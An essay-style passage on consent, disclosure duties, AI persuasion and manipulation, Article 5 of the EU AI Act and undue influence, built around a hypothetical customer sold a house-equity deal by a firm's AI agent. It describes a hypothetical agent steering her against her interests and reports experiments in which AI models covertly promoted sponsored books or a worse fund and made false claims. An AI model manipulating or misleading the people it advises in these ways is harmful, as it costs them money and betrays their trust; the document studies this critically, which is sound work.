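Patients come to a doctor for advice, while buyers know that a seller wants their money. In *Canterbury*, the court called the patient's dependence on the doctor for information "well-nigh abject", and said that such trust creates duties beyond those of an ordinary bargain. The patient's body is also at stake, and harm to it may be permanent.

The two areas of law also deal differently with someone who fails to disclose what they should. *Disclosure*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Regulatory Contract Law*, distinguishes disclosure duties from disclosure "responsibilities". Breaching a duty is a legal wrong, as when a doctor fails to warn a patient. A party who neglects a responsibility does nothing unlawful but may lose a benefit, such as the ability to enforce the contract.

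If dependence on advice is the reason for the stricter duty, it should not matter much whether the adviser is a doctor. An AI agent that answers a customer's questions for three weeks, explains her options and recommends one of them is advising her, even if it is also selling something. No court has extended *Montgomery* to such an agent, but the judges' reasons fit it better than Marshall's reasons for letting one tobacco merchant keep information from another.

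### How much people read and understand

Disclosure helps only if people understand it, and often they don't. In 2009, Matthew Falagas and colleagues reviewed research on how well surgical patients understood what they had agreed to. Only 6 of the 21 studies that measured overall understanding found it adequate, as did 5 of the 14 that measured understanding of the risks. In 2015, Nguyen Thanh Tam and colleagues pooled 103 studies of people in clinical trials. About three-quarters of participants knew that they could leave the trial at any time, but only about half understood that chance would decide which treatment they got.

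People rarely open online terms. For *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, published in 2014, Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand looked at the licence agreement, and most of those left before they could have read much of it. In an experiment by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, about 98% of the 543 students who signed up for an invented social network missed a clause in its terms that required them to hand over their first-born child as payment.

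The students had little at stake, and skipping terms one cannot change can be sensible. Patients had good reason to pay attention, so the medical figures are harder to dismiss. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, conclude that requiring disclosure, a very common way to protect people's choices, mostly fails. More text may make things worse, since *Taking Information Seriously* points out that disclosing one fact can distract people from a more important one.

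An AI agent could explain an agreement much better than a form does. It can explain a clause in several ways, answer questions at any hour and check whether the person has understood. The same skills would help it make someone feel well informed when they aren't, so a person's confidence would be poor evidence that they understand.

### Consent as a waiver

Perhaps consent does not need so much information. In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argued that to consent is to waive a particular claim. A patient who agrees to have her appendix removed gives up her claim not to be cut, but only for that operation. She keeps her other claims, including those to careful treatment and honest answers. She needs to understand what she is waiving and have good reason to trust the surgeon, but she does not need a surgeon's knowledge.

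Under English and Scots law, according to *Montgomery*, a doctor need not discuss risks with a patient who makes it clear that she would rather not hear about them. Many people would make that choice, and it would be odd to call their consent meaningless.

This reply is a serious challenge to the view that a gap in understanding invalidates consent by itself. But it depends heavily on the claims the patient still has against her surgeon. If she tells him to do whatever seems best, he must still act in her medical interests, whereas a car dealer given the same instruction can sell her the most expensive car on the lot. A person who waives explanations from an AI agent is in the patient's position only if the firm behind it owes her duties like the surgeon's.

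A customer who waives information must also have some basis for trusting the agent. Patients can rely on a surgeon's training, licence and record, even if they can't follow the operation. A pleasant conversation with an AI agent is much weaker evidence that it can be trusted. An agent could also lead people to waive information by offering to "skip the boring part", so a firm should have to show that the wish to skip it came from the customer.

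### What Ms A would need to know

Ms A's finance firm gave her $40,000 for 30% of her house. If its AI agent told no lies, the ordinary contract rule would let the firm withhold a lot of information, though consumer and financial rules might require it to disclose more. The medical test would also require more disclosure than the contract rule.

She would want to know what the deal costs compared with a loan. If the house keeps its present value and she sells after five years, giving the firm its 30% is equivalent to borrowing the $40,000 at about 25% a year. The rate falls to about 12% if she sells after ten years and just under 6% after twenty. So the deal is terrible if she moves soon but may be reasonable if she stays long.

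She would also want to know whose interests the agent serves. California's highest court has treated a doctor's outside interests as material. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), it held that a doctor had to tell his patient about his research and financial interests in the patient's cells before asking for consent to treatment. An agent that gets Ms A's trust by helping with her bills and then sells her a product has at least as strong a reason to say who it works for. (Saying so may not be enough, because in some experiments a disclosed interest did not make an AI any less persuasive.)

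The alternatives are also material. If the agent knew she could get an ordinary loan, or a state benefit she had never claimed, a reasonable person in her position would want to be told. If she had mentioned that she hoped to leave the house to her daughter, the second part of the *Montgomery* test would apply too. That part requires more disclosure as the stronger side learns more about the weaker one.

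### Does Kronman's argument protect what an AI infers about a customer?

*Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes how a sales robot could watch a customer's face and movements while searching their public social media history, and adjust its pitch as it goes. The customer would see none of this. An agent that only exchanges text could still learn a lot from someone's bills.

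Suppose the agent predicts from Ms A's pharmacy and home-care payments that she will move into a care home within five years. Whether she moves by then decides whether the deal is terrible, and she may not have thought about it. The firm could say that it spent heavily on the system that made the prediction, so under Kronman's argument, it is entitled to keep the result to itself.

The argument does not extend that far. Kronman wanted to protect research because it benefits society, so *Mistake in Contract* limits the economic case to information that is productive as well as deliberately acquired. A forecast of when Ms A will move could be productive if the agent used it to find her a better product. If the firm uses it only to pick the customers who will lose most, it adds nothing comparable to a new copper mine. A duty to disclose the forecast would cost the firm the profit from her ignorance,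 but the firm could still profit from matching people to products that suit them.

Firms also use inferences about willingness to pay to set prices, and some customers pay less as a result. A customer whom an agent correctly identifies as poor may get a discount that lets him buy. A rule that banned all private use of these inferences would therefore hurt some of the people it was meant to help.

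The insurance exception is closer to Ms A's case than the mining company example is. Her deal is partly a bet on how long she will stay in her house, and the firm, which has the better forecast, knows the fact that sets the deal's price. The old rule made insurance applicants reveal such facts to the insurer. The same reasoning would require the firm to reveal its forecast to Ms A. This is an argument by analogy, and no court has adopted it.

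Some people would not want an AI agent to tell them that they will soon need care, and they could decline to hear it, as patients can. But a firm should not be able to claim the therapeutic exception, because keeping the forecast from the customer would protect its profit as well as her feelings. One compromise is to adapt what Borden calls a "Word to the Wise" rule, which requires a minimal truthful disclosure. The agent could say that it has a prediction about how long she will stay in the house, that the prediction makes the deal look worse for her, and that she can ask to see it. Or the firm could leave the prediction out of the offer altogether.

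Ms A might know about the inference and still be affected by it. Berzuk and colleagues argue that people's responses to physical robots may be so deeply rooted in biology that even properly informed people cannot resist them. They think the effect is weaker for agents on a screen, so their argument applies less strongly to Ms A's chat.

### When only a simplified explanation is possible

Every explanation leaves things out, and *Montgomery* requires doctors to explain things in terms patients can follow. A simple account is good enough if nothing it omits would have changed the person's mind. With human advisers, someone else can usually check this. For example, a second surgeon can read the notes and say that the first skipped something important. If a contract is too complex for any human to follow, only the AI agent, which works for the other side, can compare the summary with the full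 terms.

If the agent promises the homeowner with the 4,000-clause mortgage that she will never pay more than $1,500 a month, she cannot check this against the clauses. But she may not need to if the law holds the firm to the agent's summary.

The 1951 English case *Curtis v Chemical Cleaning and Dyeing Co* points in that direction. A woman took a wedding dress to be cleaned and asked why she had to sign a form. The shop assistant said that it covered damage to the beads and sequins, but it excluded the company's liability for any damage. The dress came back stained, and the Court of Appeal refused to let the company rely on the wider exclusion, even though she had signed the form. If judges applied this to AI agents, the homeowner's firm could not use clause 2,713 to charge her $2,000 a month.

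This works for promises she can check against events, such as a monthly payment. It works much less well for a summary like "this is the best mortgage for someone in your position". She could have the mortgage for twenty years without finding out the statement was false.

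## Persuasion: how strongly AI can move a choice, and when that is manipulation

Even if Ms A understood what her deal would cost and knew whom the AI agent worked for, she might have accepted mainly because the agent was good at persuading her. Under contract law, a buyer who gives in to a charming, persistent salesperson is normally still bound. This is tolerable as long as most people can resist sales pressure, but recent experiments suggest that many people can't when the salesperson is an AI.

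In the 2025 study *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain talk about politics with 19 AI models. The models were most persuasive when they packed their messages with facts, and the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. In another 2025 study, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people to answer quiz questions correctly and paid others to persuade them to choose particular answers. AI was more persuasive than the paid humans, whether the answer was right or wrong. But those humans were ordinary online workers, and skilled persuaders might have done better.

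### Champion debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers used several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and told them to persuade by giving information.

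The human persuaders included 132 ordinary online workers and 87 of the best performers from a tournament that 1,154 people had entered. The group also included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

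Compared with the control chat, the ordinary workers moved opinions by 4.7 points, the canvassers by 6.9, the tournament winners by 7.2 and the debaters by 8.3. AI moved them by about 13 points. Among people who had opposed the proposal at first, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% across the human groups. After allowing for chance, the researchers found no person in the first two experiments who did better than AI.

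The researchers then tried to narrow the gap by coaching 43 of the debaters, who came back for two four-hour sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any moment in an old conversation and see what the AI would have said instead. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims. But they were only 1.0 point more persuasive than before, which could easily be chance, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

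Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages worked much better. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

This suggests that the AI's advantage came from the amount of material it could produce. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across all the groups, human and AI, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Some models were more accurate than the humans and others much less accurate, but participants were bad at telling the difference. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt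 their partner had lied, and false claims left them feeling just as well informed as true ones.

This result is awkward for disclosure law, because the flood of detail that the judges in *Montgomery* warned doctors against seems to have made people in these experiments easier to persuade.

The fourth experiment measured donations of real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity over seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by nearly 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence.

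These results come from text conversations between strangers. A canvasser at the door can use her face and voice, and a friend already has the other person's trust. The human persuaders may also have been slower because they could not copy and paste, or type while waiting for a reply. The researchers did not test experienced salespeople or negotiators, the closest human equivalent of an AI agent selling a contract.

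### Sponsored books that people thought they had picked themselves

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US each picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it after the study. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked with a shopping assistant based on one of five leading AI models.

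The shop had five versions. After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the shop had promoted. The detection score is the share of the books each participant named that were sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
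|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat that tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat that tried to persuade people while hiding it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Putting the assistant in a chat window made little difference by itself. The effect was large only when the researchers told the model to promote particular books, and its size was similar for all five models.

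The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the effect. The researchers had designed the study to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so labels may have helped a little, but more than half of the people who saw them still chose a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label without connecting it to what the assistant was telling them. With a label, people can see which product is sponsored, but not that the assistant has talked down the other four.

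Talking down the alternatives seems to have been what worked best. The models praised nearly every sponsored book, but the tactics most closely linked to success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them in a flat, perfunctory way. Outright invention was rare. This makes the influence hard to spot, because every sentence might be defensible and a customer who sees a lukewarm description has no way of knowing that a warmer one was available. (The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so the link to success may not be causal.)

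After the task, participants could swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the versions of the shop. When the researchers revealed which books had been sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by only about five percentage points in the three versions with active persuasion. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistant had created real conviction. Another explanation is that people didn't care much, since most in every group preferred $1 to a book, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. They had little reason to resist a recommendation, so it would be rash to assume that 61% of people would agree as readily to sell a share of their house.

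### A fund that was certain to pay less

People's tastes in books differ, so nobody can say that a participant whom the assistant steered to a sponsored novel made a mistake. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem by offering investors a choice with a right answer. Each investor first decided how much of a fixed income to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. An investor's final payout from the fund was

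(amount paid in each period − order fee) × (1 − management fee) × market growth.

One fund charged an order fee of 2 units and a management fee of 9%, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. For someone who pays in 100 units each period, the first fund returns 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 times market growth and the second returns 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 times market growth, so the second is better whatever the market does. The first is better for anyone paying in fewer than about 67 units. One fund was therefore certain to pay less, but investors had to do some arithmetic to find out which.

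The experiment had 3,700 participants, including those who played advisers or banks. Some investors got no advice, some talked with a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, and some talked with another person who earned a commission for selling a particular fund. The researchers randomly chose which fund each adviser had to promote. When they asked the model for its honest answer instead, it found the better fund 99% of the time.

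Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. This rose to 87.2% when the chatbot promoted that fund and fell to 34.4% when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers with no professional background had a smaller effect, moving the share to 80.1% and 48.8% respectively. When advisers who said they worked in finance promoted the worse fund, 38.4% of their clients chose the better one. This was not significantly different from the AI result, but this part of the study was small.

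In another version, investors learned that the chatbot belonged to their bank and that a participant playing the bank could earn a bonus depending on which fund the investor chose. Greubel and colleagues expected this disclosure to make investors more sceptical, but it made almost no difference. When the bank's chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of investors chose the better one, compared with 34.4% for the chatbot with no declared interest.

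The warning did not specify how large the bonus was or which fund would earn it. A more specific one, such as "We get £2.50 if you choose this fund", might have worked better. But being more specific is unlikely to be a full solution, because the labels in Salvi and colleagues' study identified every sponsored book and still had little effect.

Being good at the task did not protect people much either. Among investors who paid in 67 units or more, 87.7% chose the better fund without help, but only about 48% did so when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Some of them may have been following a rule of thumb, such as picking the lower management fee, which gave the right answer at that level of investment. If so, the chatbot could talk them out of the right answer because they had no argument for it.

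The same persuasive skill helped investors who would otherwise have chosen the worse fund. Of those who paid in less than 67 units, only 28.1% chose the better fund on their own, but 85.6% did when the bank's chatbot recommended it. A rule that treated consent as defective whenever a highly persuasive AI had produced it would also reject the consent of investors whom the chatbot led to the fund that suited them. A large gap in persuasive skill therefore does not seem to invalidate consent by itself. The objection has to be to how the AI persuades people, or to what it persuades them to do.

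### Do the effects last, and would they carry over to large decisions?

A sceptic could say that the choices in these studies hardly mattered to people, and that they soon forgot about them. The best evidence supports the sceptic on that second point. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 participants from their first three experiments rate the same proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants in the charity experiment got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

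This is reassuring about elections that are a long way off. It is much less reassuring about contracts, because a contract binds from the moment of agreement. Ms A's agent needed to persuade her only on the day she accepted. If the effect wears off by the autumn, she still owes the firm 30% of her house, and now she no longer wants the deal. A persuasive effect that fades is arguably worse for her than one that lasts, since she would at least have stayed content with the bargain. (It also makes a right to withdraw more useful, provided that the right lasts longer than the effect.)

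The sceptic's objection about the stakes is stronger. Participants were deciding about a £1 bonus, a book or an investment worth a few pounds. With average returns, someone who paid in 100 units and chose the worse fund would have lost about six pence. People selling part of a house have more reason to check the figures, ask their children and wait before deciding. They are also less likely to spend 14 minutes on a stranger's arguments without being paid.

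However, people do follow bad advice when their own savings are at stake. A 2017 study by Santosh Anagol, Shawn Cole and Shayak Sarkar, cited by Greubel and colleagues, found that Indian life insurance agents on commission recommended unsuitable products that were certain to be worse than the alternative. In 2019 Mark Egan found that investors bought inferior versions of otherwise identical securities when brokers earned more from selling them. If human advisers can persuade people to buy worse products, there is little reason to expect a more persuasive AI to fail.

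Real sellers would also have advantages the researchers did not give their AI. Salvi and colleagues picked the sponsored books at random, whereas a firm could promote the product each customer was most likely to accept. The conversations lasted minutes, but a household agent may talk with its user for years. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would strengthen the effect or make people warier. AI will probably be able to steer some people into bad decisions about large sums, but the experiments give no reliable estimate of how many.

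### What makes influence manipulative

If persuasive skill alone does not invalidate consent, we need a way to tell manipulation from legitimate persuasion, and philosophers disagree about where the line is. Suppose an AI agent tells a customer at the start that it wants to sell her a pension. Without hiding its method, it then gives her 37 arguments in 15 minutes, several of which rest on false claims.

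In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued that manipulation is essentially hidden influence. A manipulator covertly exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. Persuasion gives people reasons openly, and coercion openly takes away their acceptable options, so in both cases they know what is happening to them. On this account, the shopping assistant that concealed its aim was clearly manipulative. The labelled version is harder to classify, because customers knew which books had a sponsor but probably didn't know that the assistant was disparaging the others.

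The openly persuasive pension agent mostly falls outside this definition, because the customer knows that it is trying to influence her and roughly how. She doesn't know that some of its claims are false, so if the agent chose them because they would mislead her, part of its influence is hidden. If they are honest errors, it is difficult to call them hidden influence. A common objection to the hidden-influence account is that plenty of manipulation is open. Someone being guilt-tripped often knows exactly what is happening and gives in anyway.

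Other philosophers and lawyers think that manipulation *bypasses reason*. In *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), Cass Sunstein calls influence manipulative when it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This explains why guilt trips and images flashed too quickly to see count as manipulation. But most people would also call Iago a manipulator, and he ruins Othello by giving him evidence and letting him draw the conclusion. Moti Gorin argued in 2014 that manipulators can use their victims' reasoning in this way instead of bypassing it.

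Whether the pension agent bypasses reason depends on why a large number of claims is persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations, and their data cannot show which is right:

- Each claim might add a little weight. The customer would then be reasoning normally, though from partly false premises.
- More claims might raise the chance of hitting on the one argument that moves her. This too works through her reasoning, although she may never consider what could be said against that argument.
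- She might take the sheer number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Here the agent does get around her judgement, because 37 weak arguments may be worth less than one good one.

The researchers also suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less time to think of objections. But opinions that people form without much thought usually fade faster, and the AI's effects faded no faster than the human persuaders'. This is some evidence that people were thinking about what the AI told them.

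A third account fits the pension agent better. Michael Klenk argued in 2022 that manipulation is sometimes hidden but always *careless*, meaning that the manipulator does not care whether its influence shows the other person the reasons that bear on the choice. A good adviser also wants to be effective, but she picks her arguments because they are sound. An AI whose developer has trained or instructed it only to change minds will use whatever works. It has no reason to prefer accurate claims over inaccurate ones that work equally well. Such an AI would be manipulative in Klenk's sense even if it announced its purpose and meant no harm.

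This account could cover too much. Plenty of advertising is careless in the same way, and few people would say that a catchy jingle invalidates the sale of a chocolate bar. So it seems better to say that carelessness makes influence manipulative, and that the legal response is a separate question that depends on how badly the influence impaired the decision and how much the person lost.

Contract law has no general defence of manipulation, but the false claims might amount to misrepresentation. The customer would not have to show that any one of them persuaded her by itself. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), an investor lent money to a company partly because its directors had lied about what the money was for and partly because he had misunderstood the terms. He still won because the lie was one of his reasons. An AI conversation also leaves a complete written record, which most sales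 conversations don't. But she would have to realise that a claim was false before she thought of checking the record, and the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were poor at noticing false claims. An agent that said nothing false but described every rival pension in lukewarm terms would be even harder to challenge.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI directly. Article 5(1)(a) applies when three things are true of an AI system that someone sells or uses:

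1. **Technique.** It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. **Distortion.** The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
3. **Harm.** The decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

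The Act does not define manipulative techniques. The *EU Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* describe them as techniques that aim to influence behaviour in ways that undermine people's autonomy and free choice, typically by exploiting biases or vulnerabilities. They say manipulation is covert "in most cases", but a technique can also qualify when people know about it and still can't resist it, so the guidelines do not fully adopt the hidden-influence account. They also cover a system that developed manipulative behaviour in training without anyone intending it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, legislators widened the original proposal, which covered only subliminal techniques and intended effects.

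Persuasion can still be legal. The Commission describes a persuasive system as one that is open about its objectives, gives relevant and accurate information, and helps people to evaluate it. Advertising is not manipulative in itself. A chatbot that occasionally makes things up by accident is not necessarily deceptive either, especially if its provider has warned users and taken precautions.

The guidelines borrow from EU consumer law to judge distortion. Under that law, a trader can mislead people even with accurate information by presenting it in a distorting way. Authorities normally consider the average member of the group that the system affects, but they can consider a particular individual when the manipulation is highly personalised. This is sensible because an agent that adapts to each customer may say something different to each one.

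Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Under the guidelines, authorities should consider how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. However, the effect on each individual still has to be significant. A firm that uses manipulation to take one euro each from ten million people would probably not break Article 5, although it may well break consumer law, which has no such threshold.

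Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not proof that someone's ability to make an informed decision was impaired, because people in these groups are presumed to be less able to protect themselves. One example in the guidelines is a system that exploits older people's reduced cognitive capacity by targeting them with deceptive personalised offers. Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under this part, since anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may fall under Article 5(1)(a).

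The bans have applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2025. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any enforcement. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*. An amending regulation added two more prohibited practices from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados in *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). It did not roll back any existing bans, according to the information page *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

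### Which of the experiments would break the ban?

No authority has ruled on a case in which a firm treated customers in the EU as the researchers treated their participants, so the answers are inferences from the guidelines.

The shopping assistant that hid its aim seems to meet the first two conditions. Its instructions were to steer people without their noticing, and it nearly doubled the share who chose a sponsored book compared with the search page. But an unwanted $7 book is not significant harm, which is the third condition, so Article 5 would not apply. The labelled assistant is easier to defend as lawful persuasion, although it played down rival books more than the other assistant did. If either assistant sold high-interest loans, the harm might be significant enough to meet the third condition.

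The chatbot that promoted the worse fund comes closer. The bank would be instructing a model to argue for that fund even though the model can almost always identify the better one. If the chatbot made false or misleading comparisons to do so, that looks like a deceptive technique, and an effect of nearly 30 percentage points is strong evidence of distortion. Telling customers that the bank has an interest would help its defence only a little, because the Commission also expects persuasive systems to give accurate information.

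Harm would depend on the amount invested. For the investor who put in 100 units, the worse fund paid about 2% less. On retirement savings of €200,000, the loss would be around €4,400, and a pensioner and a bank might disagree about whether that is significant. Greubel and colleagues describe the Act's conditions as demanding and see a potential gap in its protection. They think financial-services law, which can require a firm to act in its client's best interests, is a more direct safeguard.

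Article 5 would be hard to apply to the political conversations and the charity appeals. The AI gave its arguments openly, donating part of a £1 bonus harms nobody, and changing someone's opinion of a policy does not obviously harm them. The false claims are more troubling, particularly near an election, but an authority would have to show that they were more than accidental errors and were likely to cause significant harm. Failing to tell people that they are talking with an AI would usually break a different rule, in Article 50.

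If Ms A lived in the EU, her case could easily meet the harm condition, since the deal may cost her tens of thousands. To apply Article 5(1)(b), an authority would need evidence that the agent exploited a vulnerability due to her age, for example that it singled out customers over 65 because they asked fewer questions. Her age alone would not be enough. To apply Article 5(1)(a), the authority would need to identify a manipulative or deceptive technique in three weeks of mostly helpful conversation.

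Even if it succeeded, she might still be bound. The Act punishes the firm with a fine, but Article 5 does not state what happens to a contract that a banned technique produced. National law may fill the gap. Section 134 of the German Civil Code, for instance, makes a transaction void if it violates a statutory prohibition, unless the statute implies otherwise. No court has decided whether this applies to Article 5. Elsewhere she would probably have to rely on one of contract law's grounds for setting a contract aside. If the agent did not lie to her, her best argument may be that it abused the trust it had gained by helping with her bills.

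## Undue influence: when trust or dependence undoes an agreement

Contract law mostly ignores why one side trusted the other. The main exception is undue influence, where someone abuses their influence over another person, usually gained through trust or dependence, to obtain a transaction. It makes a contract or gift voidable even if nobody lied and the person who agreed had capacity and understood the terms. Ms A's AI agent spent three weeks helping her before it made its offer, so this doctrine fits her case better than the ones discussed so far.

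### How the intention was produced

The leading English case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), in which the House of Lords decided eight appeals together. In each, a wife had mortgaged her share of the family home to secure the debts of her husband or his company. In seven, the bank was trying to take the house, and the wife said she had signed under her husband's undue influence.

Lord Nicholls, who gave the main opinion, started from a phrase in an 1807 judgment. Courts ask "how the intention was produced". They can accept that someone intended to sign and still undo the transaction because of what led her to form that intention. The influence is undue if it would be unfair to treat her consent as the expression of her free will. Lord Nicholls thought it impossible to be more precise, because people acquire and use influence in so many different ways.

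Undue influence can take two broad forms. One is open pressure, such as an unlawful threat, which overlaps with duress. The other is the abuse of a relationship, which may involve no pressure. If a woman relies on someone to look after her affairs, she will tend to agree to whatever he suggests, and he can exploit this by putting his own interests first. In an 1881 case, a father who was short of money got his inexperienced children to mortgage their future inheritance to pay his debts. The children won, although the judge had no direct evidence that their father had pressed them.

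Courts have no fixed list of such relationships. They look at how much trust one person placed in the other, and they can also step in where someone exploited a vulnerable person. A bank's relationship with its customer does not normally qualify, but it can. In *Lloyds Bank v Bundy* (1975), the Court of Appeal released an elderly farmer from a mortgage he had given his bank over his home to support his son's company, because he had relied on the bank's advice.

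The House of Lords also held that a person can fully understand a transaction and still enter it under someone else's influence. A solicitor's advice will usually ensure that a client understands the deal, but whether it also freed her from the influence is a separate question of fact. A very clear explanation from an AI agent could therefore leave a person well informed but still under the agent's influence.

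### Miss Allcard's railway stock

Allen (2022) describes the classic example, *Allcard v Skinner*, which involved neither threats nor greed. In 1868, the year her wealthy father died, a priest introduced 26-year-old Miss Allcard to an Anglican sisterhood in London. She joined and accepted its vow of poverty and rule of obedience. She could not seek outside advice without the consent of Miss Skinner, the mother superior. Over several years she gave Miss Skinner large sums of money and railway stock for the sisterhood. She left in 1879 and sued in 1885 to get the property back.

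The trial judge found no undue influence. He gave most weight to when Miss Allcard first learned the sisterhood's rules, because she had accepted them intelligently and with advice from her brother, a barrister. The Court of Appeal looked instead at her situation in 1874, when she made the two gifts of stock still in dispute and was living under the rule of obedience. The judges found that Miss Skinner had not pressed her and had gained nothing personally, but they held that the influence was strong enough to undo the gifts. Miss Allcard still lost, because most of the judges thought she had waited too long after leaving.

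The same reasoning would apply to someone who freely chooses an AI assistant in January and by December has got used to doing what it recommends. Her original choice does not show that she is still acting independently.

### When the stronger side has to explain

People who allege undue influence normally have to prove it. This is difficult when the influence worked through trust, since there may have been no threat or argument for anyone to remember. English courts therefore allow the burden of producing evidence to shift, as follows:

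1. The claimant shows that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, for instance to manage her money, or that the other party had gained ascendancy over her.
2. She shows that the transaction calls for explanation, because ordinary motives do not readily account for it. In *Allcard*, Lord Justice Lindley described a gift too large to put down to friendship, charity or the like.
3. The other party must then produce evidence that she acted freely. Without a satisfactory explanation, the court can infer that he abused his influence.

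In some relationships, the law presumes that one party has influence over the other, and the stronger party cannot dispute this. The House of Lords listed the relationships of parent and child, guardian and ward, trustee and beneficiary, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient. The claimant must still show that the transaction calls for explanation. Husbands and wives are not on the list, because there is nothing strange about a large gift between them.

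The England and Wales Court of Appeal's *Hammond v Osborn* (2002) shows how hard the last step can be. Dennis Pritler was a retired teacher in poor health who lived alone. A neighbour, Susan Osborn, did his shopping, brought him meals and paid his bills from his bank account. In 1999 he told her to cash in his investments and keep the money. It came to £297,005, almost 92% of his liquid assets. She never told him the total, or that the sale would leave him with a tax bill of nearly £50,000. He died a few weeks later, and his cousin sued.

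The trial judge believed that Pritler had meant to make the gift, and let Osborn keep it. The Court of Appeal agreed that he had meant it but ordered her to return the money. Her side had conceded that he trusted her and that the gift was very large, so she had to show that he made it "only after full, free and informed thought about it". She could not, because he had never heard the figures.

### Pressure without trust

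Some American courts also recognise undue influence between people who have no special relationship. In June 1964 police in California arrested a schoolteacher, Donald Odorizzi, for homosexual activity, which was then a crime. By his account, he had not slept for 40 hours when the school superintendent and the principal came to his apartment. They said they wanted to help him, that there was no time to consult a lawyer, and that they would dismiss him and publicise the arrest if he did not resign immediately. Odorizzi signed a resignation. A court dismissed the charges the next month, but the school district refused to take him back.

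The California Court of Appeal's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966) rejected his claim of duress, because the officials had a legal duty to start dismissal proceedings. It also found no relationship of confidence between him and his employer. But it allowed him to sue for undue influence, which it described as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". According to the court, such "overpersuasion" usually involves several of these signs:

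- discussing the deal at an unusual or inappropriate time
- completing it in an unusual place
- insisting on finishing at once
- stressing the bad consequences of delay
- using several persuaders against one person
- the absence of any adviser on the weaker side
- saying that there is no time to consult one

One of the court's examples was a property broker who arrived at a woman's house at one in the morning with four other people and told her that the whole deal would collapse unless she signed there and then. (The appeal in *Odorizzi* decided only that the teacher had a case to argue, so the court made no finding on what the officials had really said.)

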